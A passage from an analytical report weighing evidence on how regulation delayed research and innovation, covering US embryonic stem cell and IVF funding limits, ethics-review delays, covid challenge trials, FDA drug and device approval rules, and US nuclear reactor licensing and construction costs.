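If the policy encouraged foreign research, Furman and colleagues' estimate overstates the world's loss, because their method counts foreign growth as part of the American shortfall. Before the policy, American and foreign papers cited the core work about equally often. Assuming this would have continued without the policy, the yearly shortfalls add up to roughly 17 months of the world's research by the end of 2007. The true loss was smaller to the extent that foreign laboratories expanded in response.

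### Companies, and countries with stricter laws

Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, followed companies developing cell therapies, which treat disease with living cells. American companies began 26 new projects in 2002 but only 10 in 2005, while the number begun by foreign companies rose from 5 to 24. By 2006, American companies were again starting more projects than foreign ones. American projects begun between 2001 and 2003 failed more often than foreign ones (92 percent against 85 percent).

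Huang and Jong blame the funding limit for both results, but the evidence is weak. They counted all cell therapies, and about 43 percent of the projects they analysed used the patient's own cells, which the policy did not restrict. They suggest the damage spread to neighbouring fields. If so, it is strange that American companies started so many projects in 2002, the year after the announcement. The difference in failure rates amounts to about four American projects out of 52.

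Laws that restricted the research itself appear to have had a larger effect than the American funding limit. Constrained countries, where work on human embryonic stem cells was typically illegal, produced only 11 percent of the papers on these cells, against 25 to 28 percent in the comparison fields. Germany produced 8 percent of the papers on other stem cells but 4 percent of those on embryonic ones. These figures compare countries only after the laws were passed, so they can't separate the effect of the laws from that of the public attitudes that produced them. Still, an American scientist who lost federal money could look for a donor, which would not have helped a German scientist get around a criminal law.

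President Obama lifted Bush's limit in March 2009.

### Embryo research without federal money

The American government had refused to fund other embryo research for much longer. The most important case was in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. New federal grants for IVF research stopped in August 1975. The rules then required approval from an Ethics Advisory Board, which reported in 1979 that some of the research was acceptable, but the health secretary never adopted its recommendations. The board closed in 1980 when its budget went to a new presidential commission. Its approval was still required and no other body could give it, so federal funding was in effect banned.

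Congress lifted the restriction in 1993 but imposed a new one less than three years later. Since then, the Dickey-Wicker amendment, a clause in the annual budget, has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, which is why Thomson needed money from Geron.

Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* reported that American experiments had "virtually ceased" and that Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, could not have been born in the United States. But her birth in Britain in July 1978 is poor evidence for blaming the American ban, because Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who developed the technique, carried on after Britain's Medical Research Council refused them long-term support. They had applied for it in February 1971, as *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* recounts.

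The first American IVF baby followed in December 1981, at a clinic in Virginia, almost three and a half years after the world's first and while the federal government was still refusing to fund the research. That gap does not measure how long the refusal delayed IVF in America, because with federal support Americans might have come first or might still have come second.

The effect on who did the research is clearer. According to Cook-Deegan, IVF research continued at private centres, funded by patients' fees and donations. Federal rules on research with human subjects applied to institutions that took federal money, so these centres could work outside the rules. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that by refusing to fund the research, the government had given up its most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices. Britain instead set up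 an authority to license embryo research, whether its funding was public or private.

American officials called several of these measures moratoriums, but they differed from the pause in gene splicing. In 1988, for example, a health official suspended funding for transplants of fetal tissue into patients with Parkinson's disease until a panel had studied the question. The panel's recommendations would have let the work proceed, but the health secretary rejected the use of tissue from elective abortions. Federal funding became possible again only in 1993.

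A ban can also cover research that lawmakers never considered. In 1995 scientists proposed a way to prevent diseases that mothers pass on through mitochondria, small structures in the cell with their own genes. They would move the nucleus of the mother's egg into a healthy donor's egg. Cook-Deegan thought this was very likely a crime in Germany, where the law forbade inherited genetic changes. The American committee on gene therapy had said only that it would not consider such changes "at present", so it could change its position without a new law.

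### Waiting for ethics committees

Most research on people also needs approval from an ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board. Many committees do not publish how long they take. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) reports that applications in New South Wales, Australia, spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012, with a range of 33 to 165. The committee had the application for 45 of the 77 days, and the researchers had it back for the other 32, presumably to make changes.

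Simon Whitney, a doctor, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, proposed a way to estimate how many people die because of such delays:

$$\text{deaths} = \text{patients per month} \times \text{fall in death rate} \times \text{months of delay} \times \text{uptake}$$

Uptake is the increase in the share of eligible patients who get the treatment once the results are out. Whitney and Schneider applied the formula to ISIS-2, a 1980s trial showing that aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug save the lives of heart attack patients. They put the number of eligible American patients at 19,633 a month, the fall in the death rate at 5.6 percentage points, the delay at eight months and uptake at 75 percent. These figures gave an estimate of 6,538 deaths from the delay.

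The delay is the least certain of these numbers. British doctors could enrol a patient after briefly mentioning the trial, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain enrolled about 6,000 patients and the United States only 400. Whitney and Schneider assumed that without the form, American hospitals would have enrolled as many patients each month as British ones. Assuming equal enrolment per head of population instead gives a delay of 20 months and an estimate of about 16,000 deaths. The trial's investigators suggested a delay of six months, which gives about 4,900 deaths. American doctors may also have had other reasons for enrolling so few.

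Even if the number is right, it measures the effect of the consent form, which caused the eight-month delay, rather than the effect of waiting for a committee. Hunter argues that researchers ought to obtain informed consent whether or not a regulator requires it, so much of the delay should not be attributed to regulation. That argument justifies asking for some kind of consent, but not necessarily giving a 1,750-word form to someone having a heart attack.

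ISIS-2 was also an unusually successful trial of a treatment for a very common condition. Many trials find no benefit, and delaying them causes few or no deaths unless they would have shown that a treatment already in use was harmful. Multiplying the ISIS-2 figure by the number of trials would therefore give a total that is far too high.

Hunter's most interesting objection is that researchers work on other projects while they wait for approval, so the total amount of research hardly falls. This is convincing for a scientist who can apply for approval of the next study while finishing the last one, but less so for a large trial of an urgently needed treatment, because other work does not produce that trial's result any sooner. Whitney gives the example of SUPPORT, a trial in premature babies that was held up for years, during which doctors had to treat such babies without its results.

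Whitney makes a much stronger claim in a later book. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Whitney argues there that the stricter American system since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. Neither number comes from a direct count. Hunter notes that there is little evidence on what committees prevent, and that people can disagree about whether a study was dangerous before a committee changed it.

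### Covid-19 challenge trials

Delay matters most in an epidemic. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait for some of them to catch the disease. In a human challenge trial, they infect volunteers deliberately, so they need far fewer people and can get an answer within weeks. In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed replacing the last stage of covid-19 vaccine testing with challenge trials in healthy young adults. Tens of thousands of people volunteered through the campaign group 1Day Sooner. Opponents objected that the disease could kill and had no reliable treatment.

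Nobody used a challenge trial to test the first covid-19 vaccines. The British government announced funding for a challenge programme in October 2020. An ethics committee approved the first study in February 2021, and researchers exposed the first volunteers to the virus in March, when several vaccines were already in use. They gave 36 unvaccinated young adults a small dose to learn how much it took to infect them. About half became infected, and none fell seriously ill.

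Britain did not announce the funding until more than half of the year between the proposal and the first infection had passed. The committee's review therefore accounts for little of the delay, although ethical worries may have made governments slower to act.

Estimates of the time lost vary widely, but a challenge trial could have saved at most six or seven months. Moderna shipped its first doses for human testing on 24 February 2020, and its vaccine needs two doses four weeks apart. Even if researchers had started at once, they could hardly have shown its full protection before late April. The ordinary trials reported their first results in November. According to Hot Air's *How many lives has bioethics cost* (2021), an opinion article, a laboratory could have made the hundred or so doses for a challenge trial in a few days, and the world could have known that the vaccines worked by February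 or March 2020, which is earlier than Moderna's schedule allowed.

It would probably have saved much less. Britain infected its first volunteer about five months after announcing the funding. If a government had funded the same work as soon as the proposal appeared, researchers would have infected the first volunteers around the end of August. They would then have had to find a suitable dose before testing a vaccine, so they would have saved weeks. An emergency effort might have moved faster, especially if someone had prepared the methods before the pandemic.

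An earlier result would not have brought vaccination forward by the same amount. Manufacturers started producing doses before the trials ended, yet vaccines were scarce for months after the first approvals. A small trial in young adults could not have detected rare side effects or shown how well a vaccine protected old people, so regulators would probably have wanted a larger trial as well. The opinion article puts average deaths during the pandemic at about 28,000 a day, but an earlier result could have saved only people who would have received one of the available doses.

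## Drug and medical device approval: studies of rule changes

Once a study has passed its ethics committee and produced a treatment, the FDA decides whether anyone may sell it in the United States. Researchers can measure the effects of that decision unusually well because medicine has thousands of products, nearly all with an approval date, and governments have several times abruptly changed the rules for some products but not others.

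### The 1962 law and the fall in new drugs

Before 1962, an American company had to show the FDA only that a new drug was safe. The FDA had at most 180 days to object. Starting in 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on expensive new drugs that did little, and in 1962 Congress amended the law. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. Congress also removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people.

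The amendments might not have passed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. Thalidomide was an odd argument for the amendments, because the FDA had kept it off the American market under the old law. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the FDA was still reviewing the drug and might well have approved it. Requiring proof that drugs worked would not have kept thalidomide off the market either, since it did work as a sedative.

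The number of new drugs then fell. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active chemical nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman assumed that companies want more drugs on sale when the market is larger. Each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they have:

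$$n_t = a + bX_{t-2} + cP_{t-2} - kN_{t-1}$$

*n* is the number of new drugs in year *t*, and *N* is the number that companies had already introduced. *X* and *P* measure prescriptions and spending on doctors about two years earlier, when companies would have been planning the new drugs. Peltzman fitted the equation to the years 1948 to 1962 and found that *k* was about 0.67, so companies closed two-thirds of the gap each year. With the later figures for prescriptions and spending on doctors, the equation gives 41 new drugs a year after 1962. Peltzman therefore blamed the law for the entire shortfall of 25 a year.

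One objection is that the fall began before the law passed. New drugs peaked at 63 in 1959 and had dropped to 27 just before the law. Peltzman's equation attributes nearly all of this slump to changes in the market and implies that a recovery would have followed. But Peltzman estimated the equation's four numbers from only 15 years of data, then projected the result eight years ahead. If the slump would have continued without the law, then the law reduced new drugs by 11 a year instead of 25.

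Companies might also have run out of easy discoveries. That would have affected other countries too, so Peltzman compared the United States with Britain, using figures from the pharmacologist William Wardell. The United States got 1.13 new drugs for every one in Britain in 1960 and 1961, and 0.52 from 1966 to 1971.

| Assumption about new drugs without the law | Fall due to the law |
|---|---|
| They would have followed Peltzman's equation | 61% |
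| They would have stayed at the low level of 1962 | 40% |
| They would have changed as they did in Britain | 54% |

The British comparison may understate the effect. Most of Britain's new drugs came from companies that also had large sales in the United States, and some of those companies may have dropped drugs that were no longer worth developing for both markets. Britain also began its own safety checks in 1964, but did not yet require proof that a drug worked.

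The law was meant to keep useless drugs off the market, so Peltzman used American Medical Association ratings to check whether the lost drugs were useless. Of 80 rated drugs from 1960 to 1962, 16 were of doubtful effectiveness or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. Quality therefore seems to have improved, but not by enough to explain the fall in new drugs. If those shares applied to all new drugs, the number of useful ones fell from about 33 a year to about 15, and doubtful ones from about eight to between one and two.

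The association left more of the early drugs unrated (31 of 111) than of the later ones (19 of 113). Even if every unrated drug was worthless, the number of useful drugs still fell by half, from about 24 a year to 12. But these counts give the first treatment for a disease the same weight as the fifth, so they can't show how many important drugs the law prevented.

Data on hospital purchases supported a similar conclusion. Hospitals often bought from lists drawn up by specialist committees, and at first they were wary of the drugs introduced just before the law. A year after launch, these drugs made up 5.6 percent of hospital sales in their categories, against 14 percent of sales elsewhere. By the fourth year, the hospital share had doubled, while the share elsewhere had hardly changed. If the committees had been spotting bad drugs, the share elsewhere should have fallen as other buyers gradually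 gave them up.

Peltzman concluded that the law cost patients as much as a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all prescriptions. This figure leaves out any injuries that the stricter trials prevented, because his analysis did not cover the law's effects on safety.

### The drug lag

Critics of the FDA began to talk about a "drug lag", the time between a drug's launch abroad and its launch in the United States. The clearest examples were heart drugs. According to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. It approved only two drugs for irregular heartbeat between 1962 and 1975, both late.

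The gap in blood-pressure drugs then narrowed, although Congress had not repealed the 1962 law. The same article partly credits new managers in the FDA division that handled heart and kidney drugs, who cleared a backlog. Much of the lag therefore came from how that division worked, and a less obstructive division could have reviewed the drugs sooner under the same standard.

This kind of lag delayed the first lawful American sale but not the first sale in the world, since British patients already had the drug. American companies responded by launching drugs in several foreign countries before trying to sell them at home. In the mid-1970s they could not export a drug that the FDA had not approved, so they also had to build factories abroad. The law thus moved some production abroad as well as first use, whereas the American stent makers that later sold first in Europe stayed in the United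 States.

### Faster reviews after 1992

In 1992 Congress tried to speed up drug approval without lowering the standard for it. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency agreed to review deadlines. By 2001 a company paid about $310,000 per application. Fees brought in $137.7 million in 2000 and were approaching half of what the FDA spent on drug review, according to the Cato Institute's *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*.

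The typical time from application to approval fell from roughly two years in the early 1990s to roughly one year at the end of the decade. If the fees caused the whole drop, they got a typical new drug onto the American market about a year sooner. They did not shorten the trials that come before an application, which grew larger over the same period.

Congress introduced similar fees for medical devices in 2002, but a Mercatus Center working paper by Sun and Ferguson found that reviews did not speed up as intended. Review times had already been falling, and they fell more slowly once the fees began.

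Researchers still disagree about whether faster review made drugs more dangerous. Several counts from around 2005, including one by the FDA, found that the share of new drugs withdrawn from sale was about the same before and after 1992. A later study in *Health Affairs* also counted drugs with a "black box", the FDA's most serious warning. It found that drugs approved after 1992 were more likely to have been withdrawn or to carry such a warning, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Study Suggests That PDUFA's Expedited Process Encourages Approval of Dangerous Drugs*. Neither kind of count can separate the effect of faster review from other changes, such as doctors and regulators becoming quicker to notice harm.

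The deadlines may have led FDA reviewers to rush some decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that decisions piled up just before the deadlines. Carpenter had already published figures on drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. In the revised figures, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline later received a black box warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted to having missed four or five warnings and accused the FDA of missing many more.

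The percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so even a few errors matter. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the 2012 analysis contained such errors and left out obvious confounders. One possible confounder is the drug's own risk. Reviewers may take longer over a drug with worrying trial results and so run up against the deadline, and that drug is more likely to cause problems later however long they take. Even if the deadlines were the only cause, they would account for about nine dangerous approvals in 13 years, which would have to be weighed against access to every other drug a year earlier.

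Approval rules also affect when a drug becomes cheap. *Peltzman Revisited* examines a 2017 law that made it easier to get generic drugs approved, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. The paper estimates that the law also discouraged the development of some new drugs, because inventors earn less once copies arrive, but that patients gained more than they lost. Looser rules can therefore lead to widespread use of existing drugs sooner, while slightly delaying new ones.

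### Devices that moved to a lighter class

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their factories. Class II makers usually have to show that a new product is equivalent to one already on sale, and Class III makers have to provide clinical evidence. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, this process cost an average of $24 million for Class II devices and $75 million for Class III devices.

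The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a less regulated class. Rogers's natural experiment covered 12 types that moved from Class III to Class II and 56 that moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers excluded moves from Class III that manufacturers had requested. Patents for the excluded types jumped in the year of the announcement, presumably because companies ask for lighter rules when they have something ready to sell.

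Rogers compared the 12 Class III types with three other groups: types that the FDA moved later, types that treat similar conditions, and types with a similar record of patents and applications. The 12 types and the matched group had similar trends in the decade before the moves. Afterwards, patents and applications for the 12 types rose by 140 to 337 percent, depending on the comparison group. Other inventors cited the new patents two to three times as often.

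The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small, about eight patents and one application a year for each type. The number of new companies applying rose by 600 percent, from one to about seven every ten years. The quarter of companies with the least experience of the FDA increased their applications by about 850 percent and the most experienced quarter by about 50 percent, so the old rules had held back newcomers far more than established firms.

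Applications rose as soon as the lighter rules took effect, while patents rose gradually over several years. Companies evidently had products waiting, some already on sale in Europe, and the rule change ended the delay in launching them in the United States. The slow rise in patents suggests the change also prompted new research.

These percentages don't translate directly into years of delay, because part of the later surge was the backlog and some patents, such as one on a better catheter coating, bring no major milestone closer. If the whole surge reflected how much Class III rules had slowed work on these devices, ten years of progress would have taken between 24 and 44 years under those rules.

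The FDA can also be slow to loosen a rule it no longer thinks necessary. It moved daily-wear soft contact lenses to Class II in 1994, nearly ten years after deciding internally to do so. The delay was largely due to its reliance on manufacturers' confidential data. Rogers credits the reclassification with helping to produce a lens patent worth $930 million.

The results on safety are less certain. Rogers found no clear change in serious injuries after devices moved from Class III to Class II, although the main estimate showed a rise in hospital stays. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, hospital stays fell by 61 to 71 percent. Rogers attributes this surprising fall to lawsuits. FDA clearance had given manufacturers a defence in court, and losing it gave them more reason to prevent injuries.

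A simpler explanation may be that injury reporting changed. Fiedler notes in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of the study, that the FDA's injury database was growing at the time. Hospitals began reporting to it in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996, shortly before the FDA moved many of the Class II types. There are therefore too few records from before the moves to show whether the two groups had been alike. Rogers replies that safety did not improve after a further round of moves in 2015, for devices that had no legal defence to lose. That fits the explanation based on lawsuits, but we would also expect it if the earlier improvement came from the change in reporting.

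Fiedler also doubts that the findings apply to other Class III devices, since the FDA chose these 12 types because their risks were manageable. Rogers partly agrees. In a further analysis, moving a type from Class III to Class II made it less safe unless it had existed for about 30 years. That threshold is rough because it rests on few device types, but more than 80 percent of Class III types are already older than that.

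### How far Europe was ahead

For most of this period, device makers that wanted an easier first launch went to Europe. Estimates of Europe's lead vary widely. Grennan and Town put it at ten months for stents, while Kadakia and colleagues found a median of 5.1 years for high-risk devices. BCG's *Regulation and Access to Innovative Medical Technologies* (2012), a consultants' study hosted by an industry association, found an average of 43 months for high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2011.

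Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Kadakia and colleagues calculated their median only from devices launched abroad first, which makes the gap longer. Stents were a large and profitable market, so their makers had a strong incentive to apply to the FDA quickly. All three figures are based on dates of approval or sale, not on where companies ran their trials.

Europe has since tightened its own rules. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* models the patent time that device makers lose to longer assessments. In the model, three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development work aimed at Europe by about 13 percent. No government has tried this, so the figure depends on the model's assumptions.

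### What it costs to be first

If regulators are slowest with unfamiliar products, approval rules will delay new kinds of technology more than improvements to old ones. The best evidence on this comes from the economist Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, which found that the first device of a new type waited an extra 7.2 months for approval. It covered 847 approvals of high-risk devices in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

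Since 7.2 months was a 34 percent increase, later devices must have waited about 21 months and first ones about 28. Three-quarters of the first device's wait was time that any device in its category would have spent. The first sale of a new type of device has to wait the full 28 months, but widespread use may depend more on how soon competitors arrive and prices fall.

The extra wait costs the company at least 7 percent of what it spends on bringing a high-risk device to market. It also uses up 16 to 21 percent of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. Even so, most pioneers keep a substantial lead. Rathi (2023) found that the FDA approved the second device of a kind a median of 25.6 months after the first, and the third after 56.2 months, though a quarter of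 the leads lasted less than six months.

Small companies were less likely to be pioneers. Ariel Stern thinks this may be because they find the extra delay harder to bear, though they may also have fewer resources for inventing a new kind of device. Rogers's finding that inexperienced companies gained most from lighter rules supports Stern's explanation.

Earlier studies found the reverse pattern for drugs, where the first of a kind had an advantage in review. Ariel Stern, quoted in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, attributes this to drugs being "a relatively homogeneous category of products". The FDA has decades of practice with drugs, so it knows what evidence to ask for even when the chemical is new. For a new type of device, it may have to work out what to test and how. When the FDA published guidelines for a type of device, approval times fell by 2.8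 to 6.6 months, or about 40 to 90 percent of the pioneers' extra wait.

These studies all cover products that reached the market or types of device that already existed. They can't count devices so unusual that their inventors gave up before applying, and novelty may be the biggest obstacle for such devices. Among products that reached the market, novelty did not always mean a long wait. The FDA reviewed insulin from engineered bacteria quickly, while devices that used familiar technology waited longer if the agency had put them in a new category.

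## American nuclear power: licensing times and construction costs

American utilities had to license each nuclear reactor separately, whereas a drug company needs only one approval to make any number of pills. The rules could also change while a reactor was being built. Reactors begun in 1974 and 1975 cost more than four times as much, after inflation, as those begun in 1966 and 1967. By the 1980s, no utility was proposing new reactors. Many people blame safety regulation, but its effect is harder to test than that of drug and device rules, because new requirements applied to every American reactor at once and left no exempt group for comparison.

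### Two licences for every reactor

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency, both promoted the technology and regulated its safety. Before building a reactor, a utility needed a construction permit from the AEC. The agency's staff and an advisory committee checked the plans, and a licensing board then held a hearing, where local opponents and state governments could object. For most of this period, the utility could prepare the site while it waited but could not start building the reactor.

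The design was usually unfinished when the AEC granted the construction permit. The utility therefore had to apply for an operating licence during construction, once it had a final design. This left room for improvements, but a utility could spend most of the money before learning whether the regulator would accept the result.

The regulator never formally refused a construction permit. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, reports that utilities withdrew every application that failed. Some withdrew because they expected a refusal. At Bodega Bay in California, for example, a utility gave up a site near the San Andreas fault after Atomic Energy Commission staff judged it unfavourably.

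### What changed around 1970

Until the late 1960s, the AEC, the utilities and a friendly congressional committee largely settled nuclear policy among themselves. Opposition was mostly local. Around 1968, opponents began to contest most licences, and in 1971 they won an important court case.

In July 1971 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was not complying with the National Environmental Policy Act, a recent law that required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. The case concerned Calvert Cliffs, a nuclear plant in Maryland. Under the ruling, the AEC had to write its own environmental statement for each plant instead of relying on the utility's, and to consider all environmental damage, not just radiation. It also had to review plants it had already licensed. Licensing stopped for 18 months while the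 AEC caught up.

In January 1972 the AEC opened hearings on emergency core cooling systems, which are meant to prevent a meltdown if a reactor loses its normal cooling water. The hearings lasted 18 months and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony. The AEC then set stricter standards and, unusually, applied them to reactors that were already licensed. One utility closed its Indian Point 1 reactor near New York because the new cooling system would have cost too much.

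Critics also used the hearings to accuse the AEC of silencing engineers who had doubts. The damage to its reputation helped persuade Congress to abolish the agency and give its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in 1975.

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC stopped issuing licences until February 1980 and imposed many new requirements, including on plants that were running or under construction.

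### How long the reviews took

Benson collected the dates of each application and licence from the regulator's archives. The table shows the average length of a review in months.

| Status when the court ruled in July 1971 | Construction permit | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator had already issued the licence | 14 | 21 |
| Application was pending | 40 | 46 |
| Utility had not yet applied | 33 | 82 |

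Comparing the first two rows exaggerates the ruling's effect on permit times. Suppose two utilities applied in early 1970, and one got its permit after 14 months and the other after 40. The fast application would fall in the first row and the slow one in the second, so the averages would differ even if the ruling had no effect.

Grouping applications by the year they were filed avoids this problem. Linda Cohen (1979), in *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, found that permits took an average of 13 months for applications filed in 1966 and 1967, 23 months for 1968 and 28 months for 1969. The average peaked at 38 months for 1970 applications, then fell to 24 months for 1972 before rising to 27 for 1973.

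The increase therefore began before the ruling. A utility that applied in 1968 and waited the average 23 months had its permit by the end of 1970. The ruling probably added to the peak, since the 18-month standstill delayed applications from 1970 and 1971. The AEC was also short of staff because it had to review older plants just as many new applications were arriving.

The increase in the length of operating licence reviews, from 21 to 82 months, is even harder to interpret, and the extra 61 months should not be counted as a delay caused by licensing. The regulator normally finished the review when the plant was ready, so slower construction for any reason meant a longer review. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, the licences for two reactors took an extremely long time because the owner had suspended construction.

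Cohen also used a regression to test whether opponents slowed the permits, holding other factors constant. An uncontested application was estimated to take about 15 months if it was from 1966 and about 29 if it was from 1970. Objections about serious accidents added 11.2 months. Those about quality control, evacuation or security added 7.1 months, and those about the environmental statement added 6.4, though that estimate is less certain. Procedural complaints, which the industry often blamed for delays, had no clear effect.

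The regulator rejected or set aside about 85 percent of the non-procedural objections, including all those about accidents. Cohen concluded that the delays came mainly from the staff's own uncertainty about reactor safety, not from legal tactics. Opponents may also have objected about accidents mostly at plants that already worried the staff, in which case those reviews would have been slow even without the objections.

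State governments became more active in nuclear licensing in the 1970s, especially in liberal states. Benson found that operating licence reviews took about 9 percent longer when a state had filed one standard deviation more documents. For applications from 1975 onwards, the increase was 31 percent. But longer reviews also give states more time to file documents, which may explain some of the association.

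Even an uncontested application could take years. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, applied in 1974 to build reactors at Hartsville and waited 32 months for a permit. Government auditors judged about seven of those months unnecessary. The NRC took 33 days to get a short notice printed, and its licensing board took more than a year to prepare and open the hearing. About three months of the delay occurred because a court decision in other cases led the NRC to stop issuing permits altogether.

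Longer waits for permits made reactors more expensive, but not nearly enough to explain the full rise in their cost. Cohen cites an official estimate that each month of delay to a permit added about a third of one percent to construction costs, and other estimates of about twice that. At those rates, the increase from 13 to 38 months added 8 to 17 percent. If regulation made reactors several times as expensive, it must have done so mainly by changing what utilities had to build and how they built it.

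### Why reactors became so expensive

The most detailed figures come from *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986), a US Energy Information Administration report on 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. The agency calculated each reactor's "overnight" cost, which is what it would have cost at 1982 prices if builders could have finished it in one night. This leaves out interest and inflation, so it rises only when a reactor needs more land, labour, materials or equipment.

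| Construction began | Expected months | Actual months | Expected overnight cost per kilowatt | Actual overnight cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 52 | 91 | $298 | $623 |
| 1968–69 | 55 | 107 | $361 | $1,062 |
| 1970–71 | 59 | 132 | $404 | $1,407 |
| 1972–73 | 65 | 131 | $594 | $1,891 |
| 1974–75 | 68 | 132 | $615 | $2,346 |
| 1976–77 | 74 | 112 | $794 | $2,132 |

The apparent improvement in the last row probably comes from how the agency selected reactors. It included only those due to be finished by the end of 1986, which excluded any begun in 1977 that would take much more than nine years.

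The cost of building a reactor, including interest, rose from about $700 per kilowatt for those begun in 1966–67 to $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75. About three-quarters of the increase was in overnight costs, which exclude interest, so reactors became expensive mainly because each one took far more work and material, and only partly because utilities had to borrow for longer.

The agency could not measure regulation directly, so it used the date when construction began as a proxy. It had also tried counting rules, but the count rose so steadily that it explained costs no better than the date did. With other factors held constant, overnight costs rose by about 9 percent a year, enough to double them in eight years. The agency presumed that regulation was responsible, but the date also captures anything else that changed steadily over the period. For example, the figure understates the effect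 of regulation if builders were becoming more experienced, and overstates it if they were becoming less productive for unrelated reasons.

Other estimates from the time are at least as large. Energy analyst Charles Komanoff's *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) cites an industry association's estimate that changes during the 1970s roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity, and tripled the engineering work. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) cites a 1980 study which estimated that regulation raised plant costs by 176 percent between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. Benson lists Komanoff's book and physicist Bernard Cohen's *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) among the main works in this debate.

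Komanoff writes that the new rules required utilities to strengthen buildings against earthquakes and put barriers between main and backup equipment, so that a single fire or flood could not disable both. The number of regulatory guides, which advised utilities on acceptable designs, rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. This count probably exaggerates the change because, as Benson points out, many of the guides may have explained existing rules.

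Changing a rule during construction costs much more than changing it beforehand. If a pipe has to pass through a beam, an engineer can leave a hole for it in the drawings. Once the beam is in place, workers may have to cut and reinforce it, or the engineer may have to reroute the whole pipe system while other crews wait. At Diablo Canyon in California, even a small change to stop two parts from colliding required a record, an engineer's evaluation and a new approved drawing. There were thousands of these changes, and each took days or weeks.

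*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared American reactors finished before the Three Mile Island accident with those that were under construction at the time and finished later. The later group had a median overnight cost 2.8 times as high and took 2.2 times as long to build. It made up about a third of all American reactors, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*.

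Yet the Institute for Progress reports an estimate that the safety changes after the accident raised a new plant's labour costs by only 10 percent and its material costs by 15 percent. If that is right, most of the extra cost at the unfinished reactors came from rebuilding and disruption, or had nothing to do with the accident.

Some of the difference also comes from sorting the reactors by when they were finished. Of two reactors begun in 1972, one that took six years would be in the earlier group and one that took twelve in the later group. The earlier group therefore contains the faster projects, which were probably also cheaper. Costs had also been rising before the 1979 accident. The average reactor begun in 1968–69 was finished before the accident, but its overnight cost was 70 percent higher than that of one begun two years earlier.

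*A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects that overnight costs leave out interest, which made slow projects much more expensive. Including interest would make the reactors under construction at the time of the accident look even more expensive. The paper agrees that the accident raised costs, partly through regulation, but warns against blaming it for the industry's decline, since 40 percent of American cancellations came before it.

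*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined which costs rose for one reactor design, the Westinghouse four-loop, from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase. According to the government database the paper used, the causes were a mixture of new rules, constantly changing designs, repeated work, low morale among workers and managers preoccupied with inspections.

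Regulation does not necessarily explain the whole 72 percent. Much of the extra engineering and supervision went into meeting safety rules, but poor planning also creates work for engineers and supervisors. Eash-Gates and colleagues judged that interference from safety inspections and similar checks caused about 30 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 2017 for one part of the plant, the containment building that surrounds the reactor. The Institute for Progress applies this figure to whole plants in the 1970s and 1980s, but the estimate does not support that, because the building's direct costs were only 3 to 4 percent of the total and most of their increase came after 1987.

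### Other explanations for the cost and delay

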